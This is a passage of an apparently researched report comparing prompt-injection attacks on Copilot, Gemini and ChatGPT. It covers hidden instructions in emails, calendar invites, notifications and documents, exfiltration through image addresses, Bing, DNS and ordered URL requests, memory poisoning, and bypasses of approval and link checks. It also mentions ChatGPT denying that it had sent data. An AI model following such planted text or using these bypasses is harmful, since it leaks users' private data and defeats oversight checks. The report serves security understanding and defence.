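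In the second and third attacks, the data did not leave through the employee's browser, so neither the browser's allowlist nor the filter on Copilot's answers could have stopped it. An attacker could have used one route if another was closed, but Cato did not demonstrate all three routes in a single attack.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. It gave the sandbox flaw a CVSS score of 8.6, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as high. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The labels probably differ because they come from different scales, as with SearchLeak. The full public records for the other two flaws had not appeared by early December. Cato knew of no affected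 customers.

### The five attacks compared

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot, enterprise search | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | None given by Taler | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-24301 | CVE-2026-124115 (Bing), CVE-2026-124132 (documents), CVE-2026-78501 (sandbox) |
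| Entry route | Email | Link, then the attacker's web pages | Link | Link; a web page for the memory attack | Email |
| Clicks | None | One | One | One for the link; for the memory attack, the user had to request a summary | None |
| Checks that failed | Injection classifier, link and image filter, browser allowlist, list of sources | Limits on opening addresses; removal of sensitive data | Late wrapping of the answer; browser allowlist | Block on automatic prompts; separation of web text from instructions | Injection classifier, plus browser allowlist or sandbox isolation, depending on the route |
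| Exit channel | Image request through Teams | Copilot opening a web address | Image request through Bing | Copilot opening a web address | Image request through Bing; link in a generated file; program in the sandbox |
| Reported | January 2025 | August 2025 | No date given by Varonis | December 2025 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 |
| Fixed | May 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |
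| CVSS severity | 9.3 | None given by Taler | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 for the sandbox flaw |
| Known exploitation | None, according to Microsoft | No statement from Taler | None reported | None seen by Varonis | None known to Cato |

The severity scores don't reliably show which attack was easiest to carry out. CoSnitch scored higher than ReLeak's sandbox flaw, even though only CoSnitch needed a click. Each score also covers a single CVE, while some of these attacks combined several weaknesses. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful attack could have left few traces.

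These five are not the only flaws of this kind. Microsoft has also published an advisory for *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which likewise needed no action from customers. The number of named attacks therefore depends partly on what outside researchers chose to investigate and publicise.

### Has there been too little progress?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cato has a product to sell, but its researchers also know Copilot's defences unusually well.

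Microsoft has fixed every flaw in the table, and none of the researchers reports that an earlier attack still worked from start to finish after its fix. Because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, customers received these fixes without installing anything. This gets fixes to everyone quickly but makes it hard for outsiders to find out exactly what Microsoft changed.

Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, five for Reprompt and eight for CoSnitch. The ReLeak fixes took between four and sixteen weeks, depending on the flaw and the exact date of Cato's report. Infosecurity Magazine described the response to ReLeak as prompt, and it was faster than the response to CoSnitch. Links could still run prompts in Copilot Personal for seven months after Microsoft fixed Reprompt.

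Bing provides the best evidence for Cato's complaint. In 2025, Ravia published the list of domains from which Copilot could load images, which included Bing. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing to send data out of Copilot, and Varonis advised reviewing allowed domains of that kind. Cato then reported another route through Bing within about eleven weeks of Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory, and Microsoft did not close it until November. Microsoft's June fix may have covered a different Bing function, or only the search page's handling of images, but data could still leave Copilot through Bing.

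TechRadar overstates Microsoft's progress by reporting that Microsoft introduced the browser allowlist after EchoLeak. Ravia had already described the allowlist in 2025 as one of the checks that EchoLeak got past.

The injection classifier also seems to have kept its main weakness. Both EchoLeak's and ReLeak's emails got past it by making their instructions look like ordinary office work. EchoLeak's addressed the human recipient, and ReLeak's described the theft as a business requirement. Microsoft may still have improved the classifier between the two attacks, because a version that stopped more crude attacks could still miss these.

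Copilot has also gained new abilities, some of which have created new ways to extract data. If an assistant can create files, Microsoft has to consider every service that later opens them. If it can run programs, the network restrictions on those programs have to work too. A company can therefore keep blocking extraction routes and still have as many open as before. Cato makes the same point about Copilot's growing ability to act.

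The disclosures don't show whether Copilot has become harder to attack. Ravia and Varonis give no success rates, so nobody can compare the reliability of an EchoLeak email with that of a SearchLeak link. Cato's AI agents could presumably try far more wordings than a person, so they might find a flaw even in a much better defended product. It would be useful to measure how much time and computing power it took to find a working attack in 2025 and in 2026, much as AISI measures the expert time that a jailbreak takes.

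Cato's claim is therefore convincing about the underlying weakness but less convincing about the defences as a whole. Text from outside a company could still direct Copilot to the company's private data in late 2026, as it could in early 2025. But the link attacks persisted because Microsoft had left ways for a web page to submit a prompt without the user, and it could have closed those without solving prompt injection.

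Microsoft's advisories for EchoLeak and SearchLeak describe both as command injection, an old category for software that runs text it should have treated as data. They present each as a separate flaw that the company has fixed. The article reposted by SoylentNews, however, argues that Microsoft and its competitors have no way to make models separate instructions from data, so they keep adding improvised safeguards that limit the consequences.

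Microsoft also says that Copilot can reach only company data that the employee is already allowed to view, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. As with Ana's price file, that limit would not have stopped these attacks, because they used the victim's permissions. Old sharing settings and overly large groups can give employees access to files they don't need, and an attacker who controls the assistant can reach those files too.

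Companies can restrict Copilot further by labelling emails as confidential and setting data protection policies for them. But Microsoft has acknowledged a fault that let Copilot summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. It has fixed this too. The fault involved no attacker or planted instruction, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented it.

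## How did calendar invitations, emails and notifications steer Gemini?

Like Microsoft, Google uses one name for several assistants. Gemini is a chatbot on the web and in a phone app, a voice assistant on Android phones, and a helper inside Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Drive. Companies can also buy Gemini Enterprise, which searches their internal data. Researchers have steered all of these with text that an outsider could send. Some of the attacks stole data, as the Copilot attacks did. Others made Gemini take an action, such as opening a window, so the attacker needed no exit channel for data.

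### What Gemini can read and do

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Gemini worked in early 2025. One model, the orchestrator, dealt with the user and divided each request into tasks for specialised agents. The Gmail agent read mail, and the Calendar agent could list, create, change and delete events. Other agents looked in Drive or controlled lights, boilers and windows through Google Home, Google's system for connected household devices. On Android phones, a utilities agent could open apps and web addresses and read out notifications from messaging apps.

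Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them a calendar invitation. Depending on the recipient's settings, Google Calendar adds all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those the recipient has responded to by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. They note Google's warning that the known-senders setting may reveal to a sender that they are not in the user's contacts. That setting also doesn't block invitations from a colleague, boss or former partner whom Calendar already recognises.

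The sender of a calendar invitation writes the event's title and description, and Gemini reads them when the user asks about that day. An attacker can get Gemini to retrieve an invitation more easily than an email, because an invitation for Saturday is relevant to any question about Saturday.

### Opening a window by invitation

Nassi and colleagues sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. When the user asked about the week's events, Gemini's Calendar agent passed the titles, including the instructions, into the orchestrator's context.

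As a partial defence, Google let only the orchestrator start agents and had each agent share only its output, but that output included the titles. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later account from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reports that Gemini also blocked planted instructions from starting an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers bypassed this block with delayed tool invocation, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already published. The title instructed Gemini to wait until the user next typed something ordinary, such as a word of thanks, so that the action followed a message from the user and not the outside text directly.

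In the researchers' recordings, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights in an apartment when the user thanked it. On Android phones, thanking Gemini also made it start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. Two invitations together sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server, one by making Gemini write a web address containing the titles and the other by making Gemini open it. Other invitations made Gemini delete a random event or read abuse aloud.

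The paper lists 14 scenarios but describes no new demonstration for three of them. One is planting disinformation in Gemini's memory, which Rehberger had already done. The other two are phishing and a worm that spreads by email, which the researchers argue would follow from what they had shown.

To rate the threats, they adapted a security standard for cars. A threat's impact was its worst score for money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. By the paper's description, nearly all the attacks scored the same:

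*(equipment 3 + expertise 2 + opportunity 3 + knowledge 2 + preparation time 3 + user interaction 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5*

A score of 2.4 or higher counted as "very likely". After combining likelihood with impact, the researchers rated video streaming, opening windows, stealing emails and the worm as critical. They report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but the figure from their list is ten out of 14, or 71%.

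A rating of "very likely" means that the attack takes few resources and is easy to try. None of the six scores measures how often attempts succeed. Nassi and colleagues give no success rates, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Zoom attack, notes that asking about the calendar was not guaranteed to trigger it. The ratings are still a reasonable guide to which outcomes matter most.

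The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement quoted in the paper, Google called the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them working in its live products. Google still gave the fixes high priority. By late June, it was requiring the user's approval for more of the risky operations, including controlling devices, and had improved its detection of suspicious links and planted instructions. It then reran the original prompts and many variations, and reported that the defences were robust against them.

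### A false warning in a Gmail summary

Two weeks after that statement, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described an attack that needed only an email and the button that summarises it. An unnamed researcher had submitted the attack to 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems and is run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

The email contained an instruction in invisible text, written as if it came from an administrator. Gmail displayed blank space, but Gemini received the message's underlying code, including the hidden words. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that someone had compromised their Gmail password and gave a phone number to call. In this scenario, the number belonged to the attacker, so a worried user who called would give the attacker their password.

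Mail filters had little to detect, because the email needed no link or attachment. Checks on Gemini's web requests would not have helped either, since the victim would contact the attacker directly. The trick depends on people trusting a warning in Google's own window more than the same warning in a stranger's email. Figueroa rates the social impact as moderate, because an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each victim would have to request a summary and act on it.

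A fairly simple partial remedy is for software to remove invisible text before Gemini reads the email, leaving roughly what the user sees. Figueroa recommends this, along with a filter that flags summaries containing phone numbers or urgent security language. But removing invisible text doesn't stop instructions in visible text, which users may miss because they often ask for a summary to avoid reading the email.

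Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack, according to TechBriefly (2025). Earlier, while Google was still introducing Gemini for Workspace, the security company HiddenLayer showed that planted text could produce phishing messages in Gmail and tamper with answers in Slides and Drive, but Google classed some of those results as "Intended Behaviors".

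### GeminiJack

In December 2025, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, announced a zero-click attack on Gemini Enterprise that it called GeminiJack. The attack closely resembled EchoLeak. The attacker planted instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation, then waited for an employee to run an ordinary search. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example of a request for the company's budgets.

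If the search retrieved the planted text, Gemini ran a second search that the attacker had specified, perhaps for emails from the sales department. According to SC Media, Gemini then added the results to the end of an image address on the attacker's domain. The employee had asked a normal question and had no reason to suspect a second search.

SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Noma called the flaw "an architectural weakness" in enterprise AI systems. That description fits how the malicious instructions got in, because the product is meant to answer questions from whatever it can read, including text from outsiders. It fits less well with how the data got out, because an allowlist can block images from unknown domains. Google fixed the flaw, which had also affected its Vertex AI Search product.

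Google had restricted this way of getting data out in other parts of Gemini. When researchers at Tenable attacked those parts, they found that Gemini no longer displayed outside images and links as it once had, so they had to look for another route.

### Private meetings copied into a new event

Miggo Security, an application security company, found such a route inside Google Calendar and described it in January 2026. Like the attack by Nassi and colleagues, this one started with an invitation, but it put the instruction in the event's description.

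The instruction took effect when the user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. According to Miggo's account, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and told the user that the time was free. Miggo said that in "many enterprise calendar configurations" the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

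Suppose Ana's company uses Google Calendar and lets employees see the details of one another's events unless they are marked private. Ana has a private meeting about closing a showroom, so a colleague sees only that she is busy. If the colleague's invitation makes Gemini copy the meeting's details into an event that isn't marked private, the colleague can read them there, even though the original meeting is still private.

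The attack therefore depended on who could see the victim's calendar. A colleague would often be able to see the new event, but a stranger without access to the calendar would need another way to see it. Miggo's wording does not rule out that the attack would have failed at some companies.

Checks on outside links could not have helped, because this attack used no such links and made no requests to suspicious sites. Gemini saved text to Google's own calendar service, as it would if the user had asked for a meeting with notes. The attacker then read the event through the same service, using permissions the company had set.

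A company could not fully block this route for extracting data without losing a useful feature. The security company Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, says that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may become a way to extract data. Whether it does depends on who can read what the model has written.

Nassi and colleagues had already used an invitation to make Gemini add events to a calendar. They treated this as a nuisance that might send someone to a nonexistent meeting, and rated its effect on privacy as negligible. Miggo used the same ability to steal data. The danger of an action therefore depends on what data the assistant can put into it and who sees the result, not only on the action itself.

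As with EchoLeak, the wording did not reveal the attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, argued that the instruction could plausibly have come from a user and became harmful only when Gemini carried it out with the user's permissions.

The attack might have failed if Gemini had asked the user to approve the new event, especially if the request showed the event's description. Google had said in June 2025 that it required approval for potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, but according to Miggo, Gemini created the event out of the user's view. Perhaps Google did not count adding an event as risky, or perhaps the attack bypassed the check. Google confirmed Miggo's findings and fixed the flaw. Android Authority reports that Google also added protections against this type of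 attack.

### Notifications from messaging apps

In June 2026, SafeBreach published further work by Yair, this time on Gemini's voice assistant on Android. People often ask it to read their notifications aloud when they can't look at their phone, such as while driving. Each notification contains the sender's text, so an attacker could reach Gemini through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS or any other app that displays incoming messages. The victim did not have to install anything malicious.

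The simplest version of the attack changed only what Gemini said. A planted message could make it announce a fake request from the user's manager. The attacker did not need to know the manager's name, because the message could instruct Gemini to attribute the request to the first real sender in the queue. A driver who heard Gemini read out a request from someone they knew would have little chance to check it.

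Yair then tried to repeat the attacks on household devices. Google had blocked delayed tool invocation since the calendar work, and Gemini refused every attempt to use it. But he noticed that if Gemini asked the user whether to open the window and the user agreed, the window opened. He inferred that the safeguard compared Gemini's last question with the user's reply, and allowed the action if the reply made sense as permission.

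His bypass, which he calls Fake Context Alignment, made Gemini ask two questions. One was about opening the window, and it appeared either in a language the user didn't speak or as on-screen text that the voice assistant didn't read aloud. The other was a harmless question in English. When the user said yes to that one, the safeguard apparently treated the answer as permission to open the window. A voice assistant made this easier because it turned on the microphone for a reply after each question.

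The same method let Yair start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. By then, Google was checking web addresses before Gemini opened them, and Gemini refused those it considered unsafe or did not recognise. Yair got past the check with an address on an accepted domain that redirected to Zoom. In the demonstration, he set the test phone to treat his own server as safebreach.com. The test showed that Gemini would follow such a redirect, but the real website had never redirected anyone and was not compromised.

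He could also make changes that lasted beyond the conversation. During the calendar research, Gemini had refused to save planted information in its long-term memory. This time, with the user's apparent permission, it saved a false name and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages. SafeBreach warns that a notification on a phone could affect Gemini on a work computer, because this memory belongs to the user's account. The entry route was specific to Android, so an employee who used Gemini only in Gmail and Docs on a computer would not have received the planted notification there.

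Yair reported this to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its injection classifier had stopped the attacks. Google made the change on its servers, so users did not need to install an update. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence of real attacks. SafeBreach lists no CVE, according to The Hacker News (2026), so a security team that relied on CVEs to track new flaws would have missed this one.

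### How well did the first protections hold?

Yair's failed attempts showed that Google's changes after the calendar research had stopped the technique they targeted. But about seven weeks after Google said its tests had confirmed the defences, he reported a way round them. It recovered almost all the effects that SafeBreach had assumed were fixed, and added two lasting ones. Google had tested many variations of the original prompts, but Yair changed the method, so success on those tests was weak evidence that the defences would stop his attack.

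Nassi and colleagues also overestimated how hard the attacks would become if a company introduced a set of defences, including separation between agents and user approval. They expected an attacker to need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. This lowered their likelihood score from 2.5 to about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". Yair's work is an imperfect comparison because Google did not adopt exactly the defences they had assessed, but he worked out by trial and error how Google's safeguard probably behaved, and his method relied on a foreign language and a quirk of the voice assistant.

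Two of the newer safeguards failed. The approval check confirmed that the user had said yes after a question, but not that they had understood it. The link check assessed only the first address, so Gemini could still follow a redirect to another app. Both safeguards could stop simpler attacks.

Miggo's attack is harder to date. According to Android Authority, Eliyahu said it worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach calendar research. Miggo published it in January 2026, two months after Google improved the classifier against Yair's attack, but the publication date doesn't show which version of the classifier Miggo faced. The attack is therefore reasonable evidence that the June 2025 protections were incomplete, but much weaker evidence about the November 2025 protections.

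Google no longer describes indirect prompt injection as a problem it can finish fixing, and a member of its AI security team writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) that it is not one "you 'solve' and move on". The fix for the notification attack fits that view, since it improved the detection of planted instructions. SafeBreach reports no change to how Gemini checks that a user has agreed. If that check still relies on the conversation, a planted instruction that gets past the classifier might again supply a misleading question. An approval screen that the phone's software writes, naming the window it is about to open, would be much harder to fake in this way.

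## How did connected accounts, memory and browsing expose ChatGPT users?

Google built Gemini into services that already held people's mail and calendars. ChatGPT began as a separate website, so at first an attacker could steal little from it except the conversation. OpenAI then added memory, connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, a tool for running programs, and a browser called Atlas. Researchers have found ways to attack all of these features. Many work for companies that sell security products, including Zenity, Radware and Check Point.

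### A poisoned file and a connected Google Drive

In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, researchers hid instructions in a document in tiny white type. Acting as the victim, they uploaded it to a ChatGPT account connected to Google Drive and asked for a summary. ChatGPT searched the Drive for secret API keys and put them in the address of an image in its answer. Without the connection to Drive, the attack could have stolen only what was in the conversation.

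The first version failed because ChatGPT checked image addresses before displaying them and rejected the researchers' server. The researchers then stored an image on Microsoft's Azure, whose addresses ChatGPT accepted. Azure gives the owner of a stored image a log of every request for it, including anything added to the end of the address, so the researchers could read the keys in the log. Anyone can rent storage on Azure, so approving its domain does little to limit who can read such logs.

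Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, although in its account the victim has to upload the file. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough, but Zenity's demonstration doesn't show that. The demonstration does suggest that a dishonest employee could easily make it more likely that a colleague uploads an infected file, by adding the hidden text to many of the company's shared files.

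### ShadowLeak and theft from OpenAI's own servers

In AgentFlayer, the victim's browser sent out the keys when it requested the image. In September 2025, Radware's *ShadowLeak* described an attack in which OpenAI's servers sent the data. The attack used Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions and waited for them to ask Deep Research about their mail. Deep Research then found an employee's name and home address in another email and opened a URL containing them.

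A company can usually monitor its employees' computers and browsers, and the gateway between its network and the internet. If ChatGPT's answer to Ana contains an image, her browser requests it through that gateway, where the company can log or block the request. But Deep Research's browsing tool runs on OpenAI's servers, which fetch the mail from Google and contact the attacker's server directly, so neither step crosses the company's network. Even if the company could read Ana's traffic with ChatGPT, it would find an ordinary request and report. Google's records might show ChatGPT reading her mail, but Ana had asked it to do that. The request that carried the data away would appear only in OpenAI's records and the attacker's.

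Radware also found that OpenAI restricted the addresses Deep Research could open much less than it restricted images.

The model's safeguards stopped the early versions of the attack. Deep Research refused a plain request to send personal data, and refused again when the researchers wrote in the email that the user wanted this. When given a suspicious web address, it searched for information about the address instead of opening it. It also would not put raw personal data in a web address, but the researchers got past this final safeguard by having the model encode the data first, supposedly for security, so the later check received only a meaningless string. Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time but does not give the number of attempts.

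An attacker who can't see how a stranger's assistant responds can still test attacks on their own account, as Radware did. ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out why attempts failed.

### How ZombieAgent got round the new restriction

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025. It also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the model could open an address only as it had received it. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published on 8 January 2026, describes a way around this restriction. The attacker's email supplies a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT opens them in the order that spells out the data. To send a discount of 15%, it would open the address for 1 and then the address for 5. The attacker reads the figure from the order of requests in the server's log.

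ChatGPT never changed an address, so it stayed within the restriction. But the choice of address also conveys information. Choosing one of 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, conveys log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, and choosing one of two conveys one bit. The method is slow, but sending a password or a price takes only a few requests. To stop it, OpenAI had to limit which addresses ChatGPT could open, as well as what it could add to them. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI then restricted the opening of links from emails, except for well-known public ones.

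*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* compares the earlier fix to a guardrail that engineers install after a compact car crashes, but that doesn't protect larger vehicles. The comparison seems fair, since Radware reported the new method less than two months after OpenAI fixed the old one.

Radware also showed how the attack could spread. ChatGPT sent email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which could then send the same malicious email to each address. Because these emails came from the server rather than ChatGPT, an ordinary mail filter might have noticed the many copies of one message.

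Companies can also build their own agents in ChatGPT. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that attackers could use a single phishing link to create malicious agents.

### How a planted memory outlives the conversation

In May 2024, Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. The next month, he sent a demonstration in which a planted memory stole everything the user typed from then on. His blog post, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac computers that worked as follows:

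1. The user asked ChatGPT about a web page or document that contained the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT followed them and used its memory tool to save a note in the user's account.
3. The user finished the conversation. The web page was no longer in the context, but the note stayed in the account.
4. When the user started a new conversation, the application added the saved notes to the context.
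5. ChatGPT followed the planted note and included an image in its answers, with the user's messages in the image's address. The image could be invisible.

During the first conversation, the application can mark the web page as outside material. In later conversations, the instruction saved from that page appears without its origin, among notes about the user's job and favourite recipes. A safeguard that screens web pages can therefore catch the instruction only when the page is first read, and a user who later notices something odd no longer has the page in front of them. The saved instruction can affect conversations until someone deletes it.

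OpenAI had known since April 2023 that attackers could use images to send data out of ChatGPT. In December 2023, it added an address check to the web version, but the check depended on the user's app, and the iPhone app lacked it. The Mac and Android apps also lacked it, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024. Rehberger pointed out that web pages could still plant memories, because the fix blocked only this way of sending data out.

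By the time of ZombieAgent, OpenAI had added rules that ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. Radware found that the first rule still let ChatGPT read its memory and then use a connector. The second rule did not help because the note planted in memory contained no web address. It told ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker before answering each message, and the email supplied the addresses. The victim only had to upload the file that planted the note once.

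A planted memory can also do harm without leaking data. Radware altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, much as CoSnitch made Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven weaknesses in ChatGPT and techniques for attacking it, including data theft from memories and attacks that persist.

### What is known about memory poisoning in 2026

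Researchers now usually call this memory poisoning. They have measured it mostly on experimental agents and other products, so the results are only a rough guide to ChatGPT.

Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* reports on GhostWriter, an attack developed at New Mexico State University. The attack planted a memory in about 98% of attempts, and the malicious memories later took effect about 60% of the time. If the second figure counts only planted memories, about 59% of attempts succeeded overall (0.98 × 0.60).

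Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, describes MEMGHOST, an email attack on the AI agent OpenClaw. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false information in 49% of cases. That is much lower than GhostWriter's 98%, but the two studies used different agents and attacks.

An earlier attack, MINJA, planted memories more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The article also cites a January 2026 paper that described the test conditions as idealised. MINJA's attacker plants the memory by typing ordinary questions to the agent, which is a danger when many people share one agent and its memory. A stranger can't type into Ana's ChatGPT account, so they would have to use a web page, file or email.

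A planted memory does nothing until a relevant request comes up, which probably partly explains why attacks succeed less often than memories are planted. TechRadar gives an example from the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a page about travel disruption with a hidden sentence naming a certain firm as the official provider of emergency bookings. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that firm.

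The delay also makes testing difficult. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks waited for a trigger, and others shifted the agent's behaviour gradually. Evaluations of single steps could miss both kinds until they affected later interactions. A company that tests its assistant for an afternoon could therefore approve one that has already saved a malicious note.

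In November 2026, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers. This assessment does not rule out limited use, and it is based on the judgement of people at security companies, not on a count of cases.

### An agent in a logged-in browser

OpenAI released the Atlas browser in October 2025. In its agent mode, ChatGPT looks at web pages and clicks and types as the user would. When a user logs in to a bank, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user on later requests. The browser sends the cookie whether the user or the agent clicks, so the bank treats the agent's requests as the user's.

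Browsers normally keep websites apart, so code on a recipe site can't read Ana's mail in another tab, even if she is logged in to both. An agent that can use both sites removes much of this protection. An attacker can plant text on the recipe site that instructs the agent to open her mail, and the agent does so by clicking, which the browser allows. The agent can also use nearly any button that Ana could, while a connector offers a fixed set of operations on one service. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud as possible results of an attack.

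*ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (Gülen, 2025) reports that demonstrations began on launch day, when researchers used a few words in a Google Doc to make the browser carry out unauthorised commands. Fortune (2025) describes another demonstration, in which a user hid "copy to clipboard" actions in the buttons of a web page. An agent that clicked one could overwrite the victim's clipboard with an attacker's link, which the victim might later paste without noticing.

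OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) describes another flaw from late October. Atlas treated some input as a trusted request from the user, which could lead it to delete the user's files. The OECD's monitor labels this an "incident" rather than a hazard, but its stated reason is that the vulnerability exists, so the label is not evidence that anyone lost files.

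On launch day, Willison complained that Atlas's main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch it carefully. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, replied publicly the next day that OpenAI had tested Atlas extensively and trained the model to ignore malicious instructions. He recommended a logged-out mode for tasks that did not need the user's accounts, and described a Watch Mode that should pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looks away. Willison (2025) reports in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that he tried Watch Mode on GitHub and a banking site, but the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

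In December 2025, OpenAI published an attack on its Atlas agent that its automated testing had found. A malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent against such attacks and releasing it to all Atlas users. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it does not explain whether the agent did so in this case.

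ChatGPT can also mislead people who use an ordinary browser. In about June 2026, Mehr News' *هشدار درباره آسیبپذیری جدید چتجیپیتی* reported that the researcher Andi Ahmeti had shown that hidden instructions in a web page could make a chatbot's summary include phishing links or a fake ChatGPT security warning. The summary could also show a QR code, which moves the victim to a phone and avoids some of the computer's protections, such as lists of blocked sites and password managers that check a site's domain.

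Some flaws in ChatGPT only resemble prompt injection. In October 2026, Parameter Labs found that a link to a shared conversation could run an attacker's code in the victim's logged-in session and copy all their private chats, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The attack exploited a component for displaying mathematics that did not check commands properly, and it did not require the model to follow any planted instruction. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November that OpenAI also had to patch a bypass of its restricted Lockdown Mode that exposed users' chat histories.

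### Two hidden channels from the code tool

Like Copilot, ChatGPT can run programs in a sandbox, in this case a container that is supposed to have no internet connection. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data can leave the container through the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts website names into numerical addresses. A request to look up a name can travel to a server that the name's owner controls, so a program can leak data by including it in the name it looks up.

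Check Point tested this with a PDF of a patient's laboratory results. The attacker's server received the patient's data, but when asked, ChatGPT denied sending anything to a third party. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*, the model assumed that the container could not send data out. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the leak triggered no warning or request for the user's approval.

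The victim had to paste the attacker's prompt into ChatGPT, perhaps from a list of productivity tips. People who copy jailbreaks from forums would be obvious targets, since they are used to pasting long prompts they haven't written. Alternatively, an attacker could have built the instructions into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT adapted for a particular purpose.

In September 2026, Check Point reported a second channel. Containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could not contact each other, but they could all reach the same internal service for software packages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach text to an item on that service, and any other container could read it. An attacker who controlled what a victim's session did could make it leave messages from a connected Gmail account there, then collect them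 from a separate ChatGPT account. Blocking all outside connections would not have stopped the transfer, because the data did not have to cross the public internet. The channel had gone by the time of the report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the service, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*.

### Reports, fixes and known use

| Case | Feature | Reported to OpenAI | Fixed | Known use against real people |
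|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's memory attack | Memory | May and June 2024 | September 2024, exit channel only | None reported by Rehberger |
| AgentFlayer | Connectors | No date given by Zenity | No date given by Zenity | None reported by Zenity |
| ShadowLeak | Connectors, with browsing | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | None reported by Radware |
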